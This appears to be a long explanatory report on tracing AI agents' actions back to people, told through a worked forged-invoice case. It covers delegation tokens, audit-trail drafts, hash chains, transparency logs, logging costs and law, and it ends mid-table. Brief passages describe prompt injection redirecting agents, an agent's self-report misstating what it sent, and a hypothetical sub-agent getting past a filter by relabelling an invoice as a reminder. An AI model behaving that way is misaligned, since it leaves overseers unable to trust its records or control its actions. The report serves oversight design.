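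Private companies may do more than legislators to spread identity checks. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop expected platforms to demand strict identification from agents if the law made platforms liable for the harm agents do. If customers were liable instead, the participants expected people to be slower to start using agents.

### Who gets left out, and who gains power

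Critics say verified identity would shut people out. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and many more have documents that a foreign company's software won't accept. Chan and colleagues worry that people who run their own agents could lose access to services unless they rent an agent from a large company. They also warn that services might use IDs to rank users and then unfairly refuse some of them.

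Whoever issues the identities also gains power, because an issuer that can withdraw a credential can cut someone's agents off from every service that demands it. An identifier that several services can recognise would let them combine what they know about a person, even if it doesn't include a name. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out, but the airline needs to know very little of this.

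One option is to ask for identity only when an agent could do serious harm. Chan and colleagues would start with large payments and services for contacting people, and would still let agents without an ID use services, perhaps at a slower rate. This would exclude few more people from payments, since bank customers have normally shown identification already, but it would exclude more from phone and messaging services, some of which accept anonymous customers.

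He and colleagues compare their state-run identity system with two alternatives. The first is the EU's digital identity wallet, in which people hold their own credentials and choose what to reveal. This protects them from the state but also lets a wrongdoer reveal nothing. The second is a cryptographic system that could require several independent parties to cooperate before anyone learned a name. They accept that this resists abuse better than their own design, but say it would be harder to run and that the state would probably appoint the parties anyway. They also say that no country should use a state-run system if its courts can't restrain the authorities that trace people.

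The case for identity checks is strongest for payments, where a bank already knows the customer and the harm can be large. Extending them to everything an agent might publish would burden many harmless users, including volunteers who contribute to free software under a pseudonym. But checks limited to payments would not have helped Shambaugh find MJ Rathbun's operator.

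## Passing the person's identity through sub-agents and tools

Dana's employer knows who she is, but the email service that sent the forged invoice has never dealt with her. It received the request from a sub-agent working for another agent. Investigators can use the service's log to identify Dana only if every hand-off included information that identifies her, in a form the service can check. A finished standard covers hand-offs inside one company, but hand-offs between companies depend largely on drafts that engineers are still debating.

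### What an access token contains

Agents often get permission to use a service through OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar, for example, without sharing their password. The app receives an access token, a short-lived digital credential that shows a service what its holder may do.

An authorization server issues the token, typically after the person signs in and agrees to the request. In Dana's case, this server would be part of her employer's login system. The token often consists of labelled entries, called claims, and the server's digital signature. The main claims are the issuer (iss), the person or software the token is about (sub, for subject), the service it is for (aud, for audience), the permitted actions (scope) and the expiry time (exp). A service that trusts the employer's server can check the signature to detect whether anyone has altered a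 claim.

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which a thief can use as easily as the owner. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares them to cash for this reason. Developers can instead bind a token to a secret key held by the agent's software, which must then prove at each request that it has the key. OAuth has had a method for this, called DPoP, since 2023, and its working group discussed another in September 2026. A call made with a key-bound token is good evidence that the agent's own software made it, whereas a call made with a bearer token could have come from anyone with a copy.

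### Exchanging one token for the next

An agent that uses Dana's token creates the same false record as one that uses her login. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, recommended that agents act under delegated authority instead.

The IETF had published a way to do this in January 2020, called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. The agent sends the authorization server two tokens, one representing Dana and one representing itself. If the server's policy lets this agent act for Dana, it returns a new token. Dana is still the subject, but an extra claim, act (for actor), names the agent. When the agent gives part of the job to a sub-agent, the server can repeat the exchange. It puts the sub-agent in the act claim and moves the first agent one level further in:

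```
"sub": "dana",
"act": {
  "sub": "reminder-7",
  "act": { "sub": "billing-agent" }
}
```

Here Dana is the person, reminder-7 is the sub-agent making the call, and billing-agent is the agent that started it. Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow the call considers only Dana and reminder-7. The token lists earlier agents only for information, so they are useful mainly to investigators. The act claim is optional, so a company can use token exchange and still issue tokens that name only Dana.

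The names in the chain must identify each running copy of an agent, not just the software it runs. If every sub-agent of this kind were called "reminder", the chain would still lead to Dana, but an investigator would not know which sub-agent's log to open.

### The forged invoice, token by token

If everyone in the invoice case had used token exchange, the tokens might have looked like this.

| Hand-off | Person | Actors, latest first | Where the token works | Scope | Valid for |
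|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana to the main agent | Dana | billing-agent | Employer's systems | Read accounts, read contacts, send email | 60 minutes |
| Main agent to sub-agent | Dana | reminder-7, billing-agent | Employer's systems | Read contacts, send email | 30 minutes |
| Sub-agent to email service | Dana | reminder-7, billing-agent | Email service | Send email | 5 minutes |

The scope narrows at each step. The sub-agent can't read the accounts, and the last token can only be used to send email. The last step crosses into another company, so the employer's server first issues a statement addressed to the email service's authorization server. That server checks the statement and issues its own token. The employer can replace Dana's name with a pseudonymous identifier, as brokers do when they report Elena's account code, and keep the table that links it to her.

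When the customer complains a month later, the email service can look up the message and find the whole chain, rather than only the employer's key as before. The employer can then find Dana's session directly.

But narrowing the scope would not have stopped the forgery, because the sub-agent had permission to send email and the forged invoice was an email. A narrower permission, such as sending one fixed reminder text to customers on the overdue list, might have stopped it if the email service could enforce such a limit. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) notes more generally that limits on delegated authority don't prevent an agent from misusing the authority it has, for example after a prompt injection.

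The chain also doesn't show why the email went out. The tokens would be identical whether Dana asked for a forgery, a stranger planted instructions or the model made a mistake. Key-bound tokens would mainly help rule out the remaining explanation, that a thief copied the credential.

### Delegation tokens that describe the permission

Tobin South and colleagues proposed a fuller version of the first hand-off in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Their framework extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the related standard for signing in, so companies can keep their existing login systems. It uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and can describe its properties. The third, the delegation token, refers to the other two and sets out what this agent may do for this user.

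An act claim may contain little more than the agent's name, and the server's policy may have let the agent act without anyone asking Dana. A delegation token would record what she permitted. She could write the permission in plain language, because South and colleagues also propose translating such instructions into access rules that people can check. For example, "Only chase bills that are more than 30 days late" could become a filter on the accounts the agent may use. An investigator could check for translation errors by comparing the rule with Dana's original words.

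### Linking everyone's records to one task

Tokens establish who may do what, but most expire within minutes or hours. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a way to link the records that remain after the tokens expire. They work at Ericsson and at Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute, and submitted the current draft to the IETF in September.

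In one example, a user asks their agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake, so they don't know whom to ask for a refund.

Their solution is an audit context, a small set of identifiers that travels with each request, either inside the access token or in a web request's headers. It has three main parts:

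- The trace ID is the same for every record belonging to one task.
- The parent ID points to the event that led directly to this one.
- The delegation chain lists the people and agents involved so far, in order.

The context also shows which agent is acting, for whom, and with what permission. Companies already use a similar method, distributed tracing, to follow a request through their own servers, but its usual format has no place for identity or permission.

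The parent ID works much like the hand-off numbers in the US order trail, while the trace ID resembles the single order number that the SEC dropped from its plans. Passing on such a number may be easier for agents than for brokers because agents' software is newer, but one service that discards the trace ID would still break the link. The parent IDs could then serve as a fallback if the service kept them.

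Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types of record, which would apply to Dana's case as follows.

| Record type | Contents | Example from Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, including messages between agents | Dana asks the agent to chase unpaid bills |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what and with what limits | The main agent lets reminder-7 send email |
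| Action | A tool call or similar event, at the point where it took effect | The email goes to the customer |
| Authorization transition | A permission that someone granted, extended, narrowed or withdrew, or that expired | Permission to send email expires |

A shortened delegation record for the invoice case might look like this, with invented values:

```
{
  "event_id": "del-12",
  "trace_id": "unpaid-bills-88",
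  "parent_id": "int-3",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": "billing-agent",
  "delegatee": "reminder-7",
  "scope": "email.send",
  "expires_at": "2026-04-14T10:30Z"
}
```

An investigator can trace the email to its parent, del-12, and then to del-12's parent, int-3, which is Dana's original request. The authorization transitions, read in order, show what reminder-7 was allowed to do when it sent the email. This matters most for agents that work for days or weeks, because their permissions change along the way.

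The format is still at an early stage. According to the draft's text, the person should be the subject of every token issued for the task, but the sample token has the agent as its subject and mentions the person only in the delegation chain. The field names are placeholders, so this is easy to fix. But if two companies followed different versions, software reading their tokens could mistake an agent for a person.

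### Why the user, agent and service each write records

An investigator can't rely solely on an agent's own record of what it did. Suppose reminder-7 records that it sent a payment reminder, but it sent an invoice. The investigator can see the mismatch if the email service recorded the message it received. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want services to record requests as they arrive, without relying on the agent's description. They treat the agent as untrusted because its behaviour is what the auditor is examining.

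In the order trail, each hand-off is reported twice, which provides a similar check except at the start of the chain. The draft fills that gap with an interaction record of the user's request, which the user's software normally writes.

Dana's employer, though, runs both the software where she typed her request and the two agents, so it would write the interaction, delegation and agent-side action records. Only the email service's record would be independent. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that a separate service sign the records and register important ones in a transparency log, which makes later changes easier to detect. They acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude.

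### Where the identity gets lost

Many tools can't accept any of this information. When the proposal went to the IETF's working group on software identity, Sweeney (2026), an engineer at cred.ninja, asked how a delegation chain can continue when one step uses a cookie, an API key or a custom session token instead of OAuth. For example, if the email service accepts only a shared key, it can't use the last token in Dana's chain.

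Her employer could get around this with a gateway, a server between its agents and the email service. The sub-agent presents its token to the gateway, which records the chain and makes the call with the shared key. The employer can then match the email service's message number to Dana. This works only if no agent can access the key directly, and the customer still depends on the employer to share its records.

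An agent running on Dana's laptop might also use her saved passwords or open browser sessions, which Reece calls ambient authority. It could hold a valid delegation token but send the email through her logged-in mailbox, so the token would provide no information about the email. The remedy is to run agents where they have no access to a person's own credentials.

Language models can lose information that ordinary software would keep. An agent on a long task may summarise its earlier conversation to save space, and a main agent usually writes new instructions for each sub-agent. If the trace ID exists only in the conversation or instructions, the model may omit it or copy it wrongly. The software around the model should therefore attach the token and the audit context automatically.

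That preserves the identifiers, but the meaning of the request can still change. Dana's request to "remind customers who haven't paid" might reach the sub-agent as "bill customers who haven't paid", with every identifier still correct. An investigator would need the messages between the two agents to find the change, so the draft counts them as interaction records.

### Crossing from one company to another

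At the last hand-off, the email service has to decide whether to accept a server's statement about a person when it doesn't run the server and has no record of the person. Dana's employer can arrange in advance for a regular supplier to accept such statements, but an agent may find and use a service that the employer has never dealt with.

Reece divides the problem in two. To check the employer's signatures, the email service needs the employer's public keys, which a shared online system could supply. The service must also know that the keys belong to the company they name. Technology can't remove the need for some initial trust here, but the two companies need to establish it only once.

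Withdrawing a permission is also harder across companies. If the email service checked every token with the employer's server, it would detect immediately that Dana's permission had ended. But each call would take longer and would fail whenever that server was down, and the employer would learn when and where its agents were active. If the email service checks tokens on its own, it may accept one that the employer cancelled ten minutes earlier. Reece would let services check on their own but limit how old their information about cancelled permissions may be.

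According to Reece, token exchange can show that one party is acting for another, but an outside company can't verify from the token alone that the authority narrowed at each step or that the original person's identity stayed the same. No widely deployed system yet lets a company check all this for a chain that began elsewhere. In practice, the trail often stops at the company that made the call, just as the trail of a US trade stops at a foreign broker that places it in its own name.

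### The attribution gap

A chain can also fail even when every credential is valid and every log entry is accurate. Suppose Dana tells the agent in January to keep on top of unpaid bills, and the agent schedules a weekly job. Her token expires that afternoon, so the job runs under the agent's own account. In March it starts a sub-agent, which sends the forged invoice. The invoice can be traced from the email service's record to the sub-agent and then to the main agent, but not to Dana. This is the attribution gap, in which a valid call can no longer be traced to a task that a person set.

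Surapani and colleagues point out that sub-agents may have their own memories, hidden prompts and credentials, each of which is another way for authority to drift from what the user intended. In their review of 89 sources, few documented deployments could reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated and let the person contest it afterwards.

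The gap can also appear when an agent works for several people at once. If Dana and two colleagues each ask for reminders, the agent may combine their requests and start one sub-agent. Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can branch and merge this way, but a token has only one subject. The agent would need to record a link to each request, as brokers must for representative orders, because naming only one of the three people would mislead an investigator.

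For scheduled work, the simplest remedy is to give each standing instruction a named owner and an end date. CME has a stricter rule for trading programs, requiring the operator ID to change when one person takes over from another. A company could likewise require monthly renewal of an agent's standing tasks and stop any that nobody renews.

A new approval for each risky action would create a much stronger link. Reece proposes letting companies require a human decision at the time of certain actions, such as large payments. Each approval would cover the exact action, its target and the person on whose behalf the agent is acting, and would work only once. No agent further down the chain could remove the requirement. The record would prove what the company asked the person to approve, but not that the person read or understood it. People who had to approve every minor action, such as sending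 a reminder email, would probably soon stop reading the requests.

### The competing drafts

No standards body has yet adopted a common format for these records. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) and two other proponents asked the IETF in May for a session that could lead to a working group. They proposed a new data model for the records and extensions to existing standards, including OAuth. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's public history includes no reason.

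The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* record support that month for forming a related group on how agents communicate, but not for the scope its organisers had suggested.

AUDIT got its session in November at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The 90-minute agenda ruled out presentations of particular solutions and gave the most time, half an hour, to an open discussion of what a group should cover. The IETF does not appear to have published a decision on whether to form one. The draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz remains an individual submission, which anyone can make, and it will expire in March 2027 unless they renew it.

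Rival proposals for agents' identity and permissions have multiplied. Flanagan (2026) points out in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that two unrelated ones are both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's version now informs work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. The IETF's group on software identity, WIMSE, has its own project, the AI Identity Management System. Reece's requirements, also aimed at WIMSE, are deliberately neutral between designs.

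Other drafts address specific weaknesses in token exchange. The OAuth group has adopted drafts on carrying identity between companies and on keeping the user's identity attached as a request moves through one company's services. Individual submissions would let others verify each entry in an actor chain, or label AI agents to distinguish them from people and ordinary software. These drafts could fit together, but a company that chooses one now may have to replace it.

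Dana's employer could start using token exchange inside its own systems today. Persuading the email service to accept and store the chain would be harder, because the service already knows which customer to bill and gains little from knowing about Dana. The service also faces no penalty for discarding the chain like the one for US brokers, who can lose access to the exchanges if they don't report their part of an order.

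## Recording tool calls so that the record can serve as evidence

Once the customer asks for the money back, Dana's employer has a reason to want its log to clear it of blame, and the customer has a reason to doubt the log. The log can help settle the dispute only if each audit record contains the relevant facts, nobody can change a record without being detected, and every relevant tool call has produced a record. Cryptography is good at detecting changed records, but it can't reveal a call that nobody recorded.

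### What a record must contain

A log can leave calls out or record them in too little detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures these two failings separately. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the share of necessary fields that the entries preserve. Suppose Dana's sub-agent, reminder-7, makes ten calls and an investigator needs five facts about each. If the log lists all ten calls but records only one of those facts, the tool's name, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 20%. The investigator can see that reminder-7 used the email tool, but not what it sent.

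A useful record of the forged invoice would look roughly like this, with invented values.

| Fields | Question they answer | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Call, task and parent event numbers | What led to this call? | act-19, unpaid-bills-88, del-12 |
| Person and delegation chain | On whose behalf did the agent act? | Dana, billing-agent, reminder-7 |
| Versions of the model and its settings | Which software acted? | Model release 4.1, instructions version 7 |
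| Tool and full arguments | What did the agent ask for? | Email tool, recipient, text and attached invoice |
| Permission and policy decision | Was the call allowed, and under which rules? | "Send email", allowed under policy version 12 |
| Approver, time and content approved | Did a person agree to exactly this? | None |
| Outcome and hash of the reply | Did it happen? | Sent, with the email service's message number |
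| Time | When? | 14 April, 10:06:31 UTC |

A permitted call can still fail, so the record needs separate fields for the outcome. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a design for recording calls outside the agent's process, in which each call gets a receipt that shows separately whether the tool ran and whether it succeeded.

The log should also include failed attempts. Suppose a filter blocked the first email from the sub-agent reminder-7 because it contained an invoice, and reminder-7 then sent the same invoice with "reminder" in the subject line. A log of only successful calls would not show that it had got around the filter. According to Nian and colleagues, current tools rarely record retries, approvals and hand-offs as distinct stages.

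The version numbers are useful only if somebody recorded what each version was. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a separate trail of how an organisation chose, tested, approved and changed its model. It also records human decisions, including waivers of standard controls, with the name of the person who made each decision and their reasons. A waiver is good evidence that somebody had considered a risk, which is relevant because Hu and colleagues make responsibility depend partly on what each party could foresee.

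### How one missing field makes a question undecidable

Suppose the employer requires a finance manager to approve every invoice before it goes out. The log shows an approval at 10:04 and the email at 10:06, but the software has no field for the approver's name. The log would be the same whether the manager approved the invoice, as required, or Dana clicked the button herself, which would violate the rule. Nobody can tell from the log which one happened, and more entries in the same format wouldn't help.

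Proposition 1 of *Auditable Agents* generalises this. If any field needed to check a rule is missing from the records of every step that could help decide the result (here, the approval and the email), the result is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". Nian and colleagues admit that this is "not a deep result", and their proof does little more than apply the definition of decidable. But it matters in practice because a company must choose which fields to record before it knows which incident it will have to investigate. Later analysis may recover some facts from other evidence, but it can't recover a field that left no trace.

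The proposition covers only rules that a computer can check, such as a requirement that approval come before an action, and not questions like whether Dana's request implied permission to issue invoices. It also seems too strict in one case. If the log showed no approval at all, the invoice would have broken the rule no matter who was supposed to approve it. But an investigator could conclude this only if they knew the log was complete.

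### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code. Changing even one character of the record produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same code under a good function such as SHA-256.

A hash chain uses these codes to tie each record to everything before it. If H is the hash function and the two bars mean joining two pieces of data end to end, the hash of record number i is:

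```
h_i = H( h_(i-1) || record_i )
```

The first record has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value. Ojewale and colleagues use the word "GENESIS". Software must also write each record in one standard format, because an extra space would change the hash.

Suppose the employer's log has three records:

1. Reminder-7 looks up a customer's address.
2. Reminder-7 emails the customer an invoice for $9,400.
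3. Reminder-7 reports that the job is done.

Someone at the company wants record 2 to show that the agent emailed a reminder about $900. The hashes below are invented and have four characters, while real SHA-256 hashes are usually written with 64. The checker starts from the fixed value and recomputes every hash from the records.

| What the forger does | Hashes stored in the log | Hashes the checker computes | Result |
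|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4f1a, b82c, e693 | 4f1a, b82c, e693 | Passes |
| Changes record 2 | 4f1a, b82c, e693 | 4f1a, 07d5, 3ac0 | Fails at record 2 |
| Changes record 2 and its hash | 4f1a, 07d5, e693 | 4f1a, 07d5, 3ac0 | Fails at record 3 |
| Changes record 2 and both later hashes | 4f1a, 07d5, 3ac0 | 4f1a, 07d5, 3ac0 | Passes |
| Deletes record 3 | 4f1a, b82c | 4f1a, b82c | Passes |

The chain exposes a forger who is careless or can reach only part of the log. A forger who controls the whole log can quickly recompute every hash from the change onward. The checker would then notice the change only if they had an earlier copy of the last hash, e693, from somewhere the forger could not reach.

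Deleting the newest records is easier still, because the remaining links are all correct. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a test in which the checks caught every altered or forged entry but missed deletions from the end, since nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Replaying a chain can confirm that nobody has truncated it only if the checker already knows its length or its last hash, although Ojewale and colleagues say that replaying it is enough.

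### Signatures, Merkle trees and outside witnesses

A digital signature on each record stops a forger who lacks the private key from rebuilding the chain. But if Dana's employer holds the key, the employer can alter record 2 and sign everything again. If the recorder logs a false amount, the record will also have a valid signature, because signing doesn't check whether the amount is true.

If the employer waits until the customer complains to sign its log, the signature protects the log only from then on. Nian and colleagues point out that signing later can't show that nobody changed the records before then.

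When an employer controls both the log and the key, the remedy is to give a copy of the latest hash to someone else. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that keeps the log off the computer where the agent runs, lets operators copy the hash to storage that prevents changes or to a transparency log, which is an append-only log kept by a separate party. *AIREP* (2026) uses a separately signed statement of the chain's name, length and last hash, along with the time. If the employer later produces a shorter chain, the outside copy shows that records are missing.

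Sending out a hash for every record would be slow, so logs usually group records in a Merkle tree, which condenses the whole group into a single hash called the root. For four records it works as follows:

```
a = H(record 1)    b = H(record 2)
c = H(record 3)    d = H(record 4)

root = H( H(a || b) || H(c || d) )
```

The employer has to publish only the root. To prove later that record 2 was in the group, the employer hands over record 2, the hash a, and the combined hash of c and d. The customer's lawyer hashes record 2 to get b, combines b with the other two hashes, and compares the result with the published root. The lawyer never sees records 1, 3 or 4. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log. For a billion records, it takes about 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte.

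A transparency log publishes such roots and issues receipts. It can also prove that its current tree contains everything in an earlier one, so its operator can't drop an entry unnoticed. The operator could still show one version to the employer and another to the customer, so outsiders need to compare the roots they receive. A receipt proves that a record existed by a certain time, but not that the record is accurate or that the company submitted all its records. Records created since the last published root don't yet have this protection.

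Hardware can protect the software that writes the log. In attestation, a chip measures which program a computer has loaded and signs the result with a key that the program can't read. An investigator can then confirm that the employer was running the published recording software rather than a version that skips certain emails. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes the related precaution of keeping signing keys in a hardware store, with trusted software between the agent and the keys. An agent misled by a prompt injection could still request a signature but could not copy the key.

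Attestation identifies the program but doesn't verify that the program's inputs are true. It also can't show that the agent had no other route to the email service. The protection depends on the security of the chip, and researchers have extracted attestation keys from some widely used processors.

### Calls that nobody recorded

None of these methods can detect an event that never reached the log. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets permission to refund $450 and pays the refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. After the restart, the chain is shorter but still passes every check.

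Shaw measured how often decisions and records fail to match in the decision service of Oathpost, a product that allows or refuses agents' tool calls. The service saves a record of each decision before it answers, and does not answer if it can't save the record. Shaw disrupted the service in 13 ways, such as crashing its database, cutting its network connection and filling its disk. The test software kept its own list of every request and answer to compare with the service's chain of records. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, every decision that the test software received had exactly one matching record.

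Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed each record slightly before saving it to disk. Crashing the database now lost seven decisions over five runs, at least one in each. All five chains still passed verification, which shows why a company can't use that check to find gaps in its log.

The log also contained decisions that the software did not receive in time. It recorded 287 requests that got no answer and 4,548 that were answered after the two-second deadline, when an agent's software would normally have given up. An entry showing that reminder-7 was allowed to send the email therefore doesn't prove that reminder-7 sent it, so a company needs another record for the outcome.

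A system that never loses a record must stop the agent whenever the log is unavailable. By default, Oathpost instead lets calls run and leaves a marker on the agent's side to show that no decision was recorded. Shaw lists other systems that allow records to be lost. The policy engine OPA holds its decision logs in memory and drops the oldest when space runs out, and a gateway for language models silently lost audit data in production.

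Chrome and Safari reject most website certificates that lack proof of submission to public transparency logs, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. An email or payment service could make unrecorded tool calls less useful in the same way, by refusing an agent's call unless it came with a log receipt. This would give the service the role brokers have in the order trail, but few services have a reason to take it on.

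### Who should write the record

The agent's own software has access to the most information, including the instructions, the documents the agent read and the attempts it abandoned. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, uses this information to link each prompt, response and tool call to its input and output data. It extends W3C PROV, a standard vocabulary for describing where data came from, and its developers tested it on a workflow that ran across small local devices, a cloud service and a supercomputer. If reminder-7 had copied the false bank details from a message in a customer's file, such links could lead an investigator to that message.

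An agent's own account of its actions isn't enough as evidence, and an agent that can write to its log files may be able to change them. *Epistemic Guard* therefore signs a receipt built from the tool call and has no function for signing the model's own account or untrusted text from a tool.

A proxy between the agent and its tools, like the gateway that held the shared key in Dana's case, can write such receipts without relying on the model. It receives the exact arguments of each call and can block the call or hold it for approval. But it can't record calls that bypass it, so its record is complete only if the agent has no working credentials of its own.

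The service that receives a call has the best evidence that the call happened. Here that is the email service, which also has less at stake in the dispute than Dana's employer, but it may have no information about Dana.

The strongest check is to compare two of these records. Suppose the email service lists 41 messages sent with the employer's key on 14 April, while the employer's proxy lists 40. Either the extra message bypassed the proxy or the proxy lost its record of it. The discrepancy would not show in either log alone, even if the log was properly signed. The US order trail uses the same kind of comparison to find missing reports. When an agent runs a command on its own computer, no outside service keeps a second record to compare.

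### What recording does to speed

The best-known measurement is in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026). Aegis has a small library that a developer adds to the agent's program, and a separate gateway. When the model issues a tool call, the library pauses it and sends the details to the gateway. The gateway extracts all the text, checks it against 22 patterns typical of attacks and applies the company's rules. The gateway then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for up to five minutes while a person decides. It signs a record of each decision and adds the record to a hash chain. Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks.

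Across 1,000 calls on a local installation, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. Yuan and colleagues don't list saving the record among the steps included in the measured delay, and a gateway in another city would add more.

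They also tested Aegis's blocking, which stopped all 48 attacks in a collection based on known techniques and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries containing an "or" condition. Since Aegis's patterns target the same categories as the attacks, the perfect score doesn't show how it would handle new attacks. Neither test measured whether the log was complete. Nian and colleagues cite these results as evidence that auditing is practical, but the two teams overlap, so this isn't independent confirmation. They also note that Aegis records which agent made a call but not the full delegation chain, so its log might not lead to Dana.

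Other measurements differ by a factor of more than 20,000 because they cover different work. The fastest comes from *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds controls on tool calls into the operating system.

| System | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Governed MCP* | Adding a hash-chained entry to a temporary store in memory | 0.73 microseconds |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All security checks on a request with one tool call, mostly verifying signatures | About 174 microseconds |
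| Yuan and colleagues | Sending the call to a gateway and checking it against patterns and rules | 8.3 milliseconds |
| Shaw | Adding a record to a database and waiting until it is safely on disk | 15.6 milliseconds |

Hashing and signing therefore take little time. Most of the delay comes from sending data between programs and ensuring that records survive a crash. Even 15.6 milliseconds is under 2% of a one-second model call.

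The limit on volume is more serious than the delay. In a hash chain, each record needs the previous record's hash, so Oathpost has to add a customer's records one at a time. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's chain could handle a median of about 58 decisions a second before responses became slow. With a 50-millisecond delay added in each direction between the service and its database, the service refused most requests. A large company would have to split its log into several chains or save many records in one operation. Saving records together can be much faster. Shaw cites a prototype by Beshane that handled about 242 requests a second when it saved each record separately and 27,193 when it buffered them, although a crash can destroy any records still in the buffer.

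### Storing a billion calls a day

Nobody publishes a count of all the tool calls agents make. If the total were a billion a day, it would average about 11,600 a second. Recording them at the speed of Shaw's laptop would take about 200 separate chains running around the clock, each on its own machine.

The storage a company needs depends almost entirely on how much of each call it keeps. Each log entry in *Governed MCP* holds a time, an agent, a tool, a hash of the arguments, the decision and the previous hash, which would take about 120 bytes in compact form. A signature adds 64 bytes, and codes for the person, the task and the parent event add about 50, so 250 bytes is enough. The other sizes below are assumptions, as is the price of two cents per gigabyte per month, roughly what large cloud companies charge for ordinary storage. The estimate is for one uncompressed copy that the company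 deletes after 183 days.

| What the company keeps | Size per call | Added per day | Total stored | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes, hashes and a signature | 250 bytes | 250 gigabytes | 46 terabytes | About $900 |
| The same in readable text, with a short summary | 1 kilobyte | 1 terabyte | 183 terabytes | About $3,700 |
| Full arguments and replies | 20 kilobytes | 20 terabytes | 3,660 terabytes | About $73,000 |

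An agent that works from screenshots could easily need a megabyte per call, which would raise the last figure to about $3.7 million a month. Backups, searching and linking records between companies would add to all of these costs. Still, a billion calls is only about one six-hundredth of the events the CAT took in on an average trading day in 2024, so cost is a weak reason for not keeping the basic record of each call.

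A company can also keep the hashes for years and the contents for a few months. In *aiAuthZ*, each link of the chain covers only a hash of the contents, so the operator can erase the contents without breaking the chain. The drawback is that the operator can't then recover the forged invoice from its hash, and can only use the hash to check a copy that the customer supplies.

### What the law already requires

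The EU's AI Act imposes the most general logging duty. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties don't apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted changes to the Act. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that they mainly postponed deadlines. The changes delayed the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. A timeline by the Parliament's research service, in *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2025),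 also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

Even then, the Act would probably not require a log of Dana's forged invoice, because chasing unpaid business bills isn't on the high-risk list. For systems that are on the list, Article 12 mostly describes what logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring how the system works, and lets the company choose the fields. It specifies fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Article 12 doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident or, for most systems, to name the person behind an action, so a company could comply and still lack the field an investigator needs.

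Older rules elsewhere apply to computer systems in general, so they cover agents indirectly. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, has required organisations since 2022 to keep logs of all their computer systems for 180 days. US health privacy rules require hospitals and insurers to give each user a unique identifier and to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. But if an agent uses a nurse's login, its activity will be recorded under the nurse's name.

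US brokers are subject to a rule that comes closer to requiring tamper-evident records. Since the SEC amended its record-keeping rule in 2022, a broker may store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or in a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person who made it. The broker must keep many of these records for three or six years. The rule covers an agent's messages and orders if they count as the broker's business records, but it doesn't require a separate record of every tool call.

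Since December 2017, US federal courts have accepted a qualified person's written certificate that an electronic system produces accurate results or that a copy of data matches the original. Experts usually show that a copy matches by comparing hashes. With a certificate, the company normally doesn't need to send a witness to establish that the log is genuine. The customer's lawyers can still argue that the log is incomplete, which a hash chain can't disprove.

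## Deciding from the record who is responsible

Dana may have done nothing wrong even if the employer's log is complete and unaltered and connects the forged invoice to Dana's request without a gap. An investigator has to work out why the sub-agent, reminder-7, sent the invoice before anyone can fairly decide who should be held responsible for it.

### Four explanations for one invoice

A complete log rules out a thief with a copied key, because it shows reminder-7 making the call. Four explanations remain.

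| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dana asked for the forgery | Her own words, or her approval of the finished invoice | A harmless request, with the invoice first appearing later in the run |
| Her employer set the agent up carelessly | Settings that let it send invoices without approval, a waived control, earlier warnings | Tests and limits that a careful company would consider adequate |
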